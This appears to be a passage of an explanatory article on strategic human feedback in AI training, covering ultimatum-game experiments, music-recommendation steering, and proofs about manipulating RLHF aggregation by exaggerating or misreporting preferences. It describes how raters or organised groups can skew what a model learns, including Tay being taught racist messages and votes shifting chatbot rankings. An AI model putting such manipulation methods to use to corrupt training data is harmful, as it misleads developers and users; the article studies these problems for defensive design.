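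Participants sacrificed very little money. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might disappear with larger sums. The webcam picture may also have contributed to the effect, because only the people training an AI saw it, and it may have made them feel watched.

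The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. Rejecting a low offer would teach the AI to make better offers if it learned what people refuse, but if it copied participants' choices, it would learn how to respond to offers, not how to make them. Participants had to guess what their choices would teach the AI, as most people do when they rate a chatbot's replies.

### Calculation or habit?

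*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. Participants again gave up money to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them back for a second session and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour in the second.

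This persistence is hard to explain if people reject low offers only to influence an AI, because there was no AI to influence in the second session. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, people's choices would still be misleading data even after a developer stopped training on them.

Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences.

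*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this. In this study, some participants learned that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A participant who later proposes how to split $10 with the AI can keep $9 if it has learned to accept $1, but only $6 if it has learned to refuse anything below $4. A participant who wants the most money should therefore accept every low offer now, because that pays more in both sessions.

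Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result suggests that participants weren't carefully pursuing money, but someone who wanted the AI to stand up for fairness could also have rejected low offers after careful thought.

Other researchers have found less concern for the people an AI will affect later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had people make choices that trained an algorithm, which would affect the earnings of a future group. Participants who knew this behaved more generously only if the algorithm might also harm them. This conflicts with the finding that people train an AI to be fair, even one they will never encounter. The tasks differed, so the conflict may come from what people had to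 give up or how they pictured those affected.

The number of people training a system also matters. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When responsibility was spread more thinly, people made more selfish choices, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. They found that a change in incentives did not explain the more selfish choices. An annotator whose work is a tiny part of a training set may likewise feel little responsibility for what the system learns.

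### Steering a music player

Users of recommendation systems, such as those for songs or videos, have a more direct reason to influence the system, because they receive the results themselves. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategic user as one who considers how an action will change later recommendations.

Suppose a listener would get 3 units of enjoyment from a silly pop song. They expect that if they play it, the app will replace ten later songs with similar ones, each giving them 0.5 units less than the song it replaces. Playing the song would gain them 3 units and lose them 5, so they skip it. If they believe the app learns only from likes, they can play the song without pressing like. The app then records different behaviour, even though their taste is the same.

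To test for such behaviour, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told half of them that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and told the others that it was being used to study what the general population likes.

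Before the second session, some participants read that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes. Others read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song, and the rest received neither message. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the songs cannot explain differences between the groups.

Participants who thought the system tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations used the buttons on 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

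Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but two results are hard to explain that way. The message about listening time did not mention likes, yet people who read it used the buttons on three fewer songs than people who received no information. The prospect of recommendations also led frequent users of music services to use the buttons on 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users. Frequent users presumably had more to gain from good recommendations, or knew better how to get them.

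These figures show that people adapt their feedback, but not that the feedback is false. Someone who "likes" 12 songs they enjoy gives the system more information than someone who "likes" six, and is no less truthful. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that people put more effort into feedback when they benefit from it than that they misreport their tastes.

The evidence of misreporting comes mainly from a survey at the end. One participant "hated that Blink 182 song" but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked to keep similar artists from filling their feed. Some kept several accounts or used private browsing so that certain choices wouldn't affect their recommendations. One played music they disliked to throw off the algorithm.

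About 47% of participants described deliberately influencing the systems they use in everyday life, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and these percentages are rough because the results seem to have varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47% figure. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar songs, which may have prompted people to report doing the same.

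Adapted feedback can mislead a company even when users mean to help. If a music service tests a new algorithm and users click "like" more often, the company might conclude that they prefer the new recommendations. But the users might dislike the recommendations and be trying harder to correct them.

### Is strategic feedback a lie?

On a common definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to get somebody else to believe it. Much of the behaviour in these studies doesn't fit that definition:

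| Action | What it could mean | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting $2 to train an AI | "I refuse this offer" | No |
| Giving a thumbs-up to a song one dislikes | "I like this song" | Yes |
| The same thumbs-up | "Play me more like this" | Not if they want similar songs |
| Scoring a reply 10 when one thinks it deserves 6 | "I think this reply deserves a 10" | Yes |

A person who rejects $2 actually gives up the money, so their choice misleads a developer only if the developer treats it as evidence of what the person would do when no AI was learning from them. Sutter argued that a true message can be deceptive if the sender intends it to be, as when senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver to disbelieve it. But the participants in the ultimatum experiments had no obvious wish to deceive anyone.

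The meaning of a thumbs-up is less clear, because platforms rarely define it. A user who sees it as an instruction to the system can press it for a bad song without feeling dishonest, so even a strong aversion to lying would not stop them.

Developers can partly control whether strategic feedback involves lying through the wording of their questions. If the question is "Which reply do you think is more accurate?", a rater who answers strategically has to state something they believe is false. A rater asked "Which reply should the system give in future?" can choose a reply to influence the system's behaviour and still be honest. The second question suits a developer who treats raters as representatives of the public, but it is a poor way to find out which reply is more accurate, because raters may prefer the less accurate one for other reasons.

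### Why averages reward exaggeration

A rater who knows that exaggerating a score is lying may still gain by doing it, depending on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose three people score a chatbot's style from 0 to 10. Their true scores are 6, 5 and 1, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own.

| Scores reported | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 1 (all honest) | 4 | 5 |
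| 10, 5, 1 (first person exaggerates) | 5.33 | 5 |
| 10, 5, 0 (first and third exaggerate) | 5 | 5 |

The first person can raise the average from 4 to 5.33 by reporting a 10, which brings it closer to the 6 they want. The third person can then pull it back to 5 by reporting a 0. Neither can then do better, and the second person is already satisfied. The final average is reasonable, but the reports make the disagreement look much greater than it is.

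The median, the middle score when the scores are in order, gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The first person can report anything from 5 to 10 without changing it, and reporting less than 5 would move it further from what they want. Similarly, the third person can report anything up to 5 without changing it, and reporting more than 5 would move it further from what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof in this example. Its disadvantage is that it ignores how strongly people feel. The third person's score could be 1 or 4, and the median would still be 5.

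Exaggeration achieves much less in a large group. With 1,000 raters, one person can move the average by at most 0.01, by changing a 0 to a 10. Someone who reports a 10 instead of a 6 moves it by 0.004. If each point on the final score is worth $10 to them, the lie earns them 4 cents, so a lying cost of 5 cents is enough to keep them honest. In the group of three, the same exaggeration would earn them $13.33.

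This protection fails if raters act together. If 250 of the 1,000 raters each report a 10 instead of a 6, the average rises by a full point, which is worth $10 to each of them. Any member could still tell the truth and lose only 4 cents, so the plan depends on members feeling obliged to one another. The experiments on promises suggest that many would, since people often keep informal agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

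### Pretending to hate a rival's strengths

Raters who compare two replies can exaggerate a preference by being unusually consistent, even though they can't give an extreme score such as 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who chooses detailed replies 70% of the time seems to value them moderately, with a reward lead of about 0.8, while one who chooses them 99% of the time seems to value them far more, with a lead of about 4.6.

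Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters, and it works as follows if we suppose that the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Reply A offers some of each, while reply B is more detailed but not warm at all:

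| | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the total chooses A. The first rater prefers B, so they pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Reply A now appears worthless to them, so its apparent total drops to 0.50 and the method chooses B. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and reduces the second rater's to zero. A method designed to protect the worst-off rater is vulnerable to the same trick.

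One rater can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose ten raters each value reply A at 0.99, for a total of 9.9, and an eleventh doesn't care about it. Reply B is worth 0.1 to the eleventh rater and nothing to the others. B also contains bullet points, which none of the raters care about, but the eleventh pretends to love them so that B appears to be worth 10 to that rater. The method chooses B, and the total real benefit falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

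This example simplifies a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It depends on unlucky conditions, because the ten honest raters must have mild preferences and the method must accept a report from one person that is ten times as strong as anyone else's. The method also estimates each rater's preferences separately before adding them up. If a developer instead pools everybody's clicks, one rater among many could probably do less harm.

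#### The cost of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any fully strategyproof method can perform very badly. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that if a voting rule can choose any of three or more options and nobody can ever gain by voting insincerely, the rule must always choose the same voter's favorite.

Suppose ten people are choosing a chatbot's style. The first person values style A at 1 and style B at 0.99. The other nine value A at almost nothing and B at 1. A rule that always follows the first person chooses A, which gives a total benefit of about 1, while B would have given 9.99. In general, with k raters, a fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the possible benefit. Randomizing the rule doesn't remove this limit.

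Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of a reply, such as detail or warmth, and how uncertain the estimate is.
2. It takes the median value for each feature across the raters.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best when the uncertain values turn out as badly as they plausibly could.

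A rater now gains little by pretending to hate warmth, because an extreme report affects the median no more than a moderate one on the same side. Raters may still gain slightly from errors in the estimates. The upper bound on that gain is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so quadrupling n halves the bound.

The method needs a lot of data. Part of the guaranteed limit on its losses is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each provides. If the number of raters doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant, so the total rises eightfold. The method also requires ratings to be linked by rater, and a single thumbs-up from a user is of very little use to it.

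The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. That assumption fails in the example with replies A and B, where the only way to get more detail was to give up warmth. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average. If a minority feels strongly about something, the gap between them can remain however many raters there are.

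### When an honest click is the best click

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that raters can gain by overstating their preferences and identifies conditions under which this incentive disappears.

Under its assumptions, a system trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people as a lottery that, for each question, draws one rater at random and follows that rater's choice. Suppose a rater slightly prefers reply A, and reporting this honestly means choosing A 60% of the time. When the lottery draws her, the system gives A 60% of the time, but she would like it to give A every time, so she gains by always choosing A.

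Now suppose that people always choose the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight. The woman already clicks A every time she sees the question. If she clicked B instead, she would only get a worse answer when the lottery drew her, so she has no reason to misreport. The training method becomes strategyproof as raters' choices become perfectly consistent, provided that questions come up in the same proportions in training and in use.

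This result also makes the incentive to overstate look less sinister. A rater who always clicks the reply they slightly prefer makes their preference look stronger than it is, but says nothing false about which reply is better, so lying aversion gives them little reason to stop.

Real training meets neither condition exactly. Raters don't always make the same choice when shown the same pair twice, and developers choose many training questions deliberately, for example to cover rare dangers. A rater might then gain by answering a rare question falsely, if the system applied what it learned to common ones.

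Perfect consistency also has a drawback, because a click no longer shows how strongly someone feels. If 99 people barely prefer A and one person would suffer badly from it, the lottery still gives A 99% of the time. The paper proves that the benefit people get from such a lottery can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible benefit. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, however, the losses were limited, because minorities with strong preferences did not face majorities with weak ones.

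#### Burying the strongest rival

The lottery handles each pair of replies separately, but a developer may want the system to choose the best of many replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that training on comparisons can work like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

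Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins. If the two supporters of B pretend that A is worse than C, B wins:

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B's supporters rank A last | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B's supporters have to click on C when they compare it with A, even though they know A is better. Unlike the woman who always clicks A, they are making a false statement, so lying aversion could deter them. The trick is also risky because if they misjudge the other raters' opinions, they may help C, their least favourite reply, to win.

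An and Du include robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems in this field.

### Do raters actually try?

Proofs that raters could gain by manipulating training do not show that any of them try to. A rater would have to know roughly how the developer combines ratings, what other people are likely to report and how the system will generalise from the result. Annotators usually know none of this. They may never learn which model they helped to train, and a company may drop someone whose answers differ too much from their colleagues'. For most annotators, saving time is a more obvious benefit than slightly changing a future chatbot.

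There is little direct evidence about annotators. The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose seems to have acted out of frustration, not to promote a particular view.

There is better evidence that members of the public will try to influence what an AI learns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. No theory of voting is needed to explain why those users tried, because they could see what Tay said next and many of them were trying to teach it the same things.

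More recent systems can also be influenced. Studies in 2025 found that a few hundred votes could change a public ranking of chatbots, and that user ratings could alter a model. The studies do not show how often small groups attempt this. A higher ranking can bring a company publicity and customers, so its supporters may have much more to gain from influencing feedback than an ordinary annotator does.

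The proofs also assume that people work out how their feedback will affect the model, which the ultimatum experiments make doubtful. Participants who trained an AI to respond to offers passed up money in both sessions, and others went on rejecting low offers after the training ended. People like this might reward replies that seem fair or kind without considering the effect on the model. A median would limit the influence of one such person, but a large majority with the same impulse would still push the model in a common direction without anyone planning it.

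Individuals also usually have less to gain from influencing a shared model than a personal one. A listener who trains their own music feed is the only person training it and gets all the benefit, which may be why so many people report doing it. An annotator among thousands has almost no influence on the model and may never use it. If people respond to the benefit they expect, strategic feedback should be most common in personalised systems, where it harms few other people, and least common in large pools of paid annotators. Organised groups are the main exception, because they can have a large effect on a system that many others use.

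A developer could test its own annotators by giving two random groups the same pairs of replies. It would truthfully tell one group that their choices will train a model and the other that theirs will not. If the first group favours, say, more cautious replies than the second, knowing about the training has changed their answers. The habit that Treiman and colleagues found is a reason to use new annotators, since people who have trained models before may answer as if they still were.
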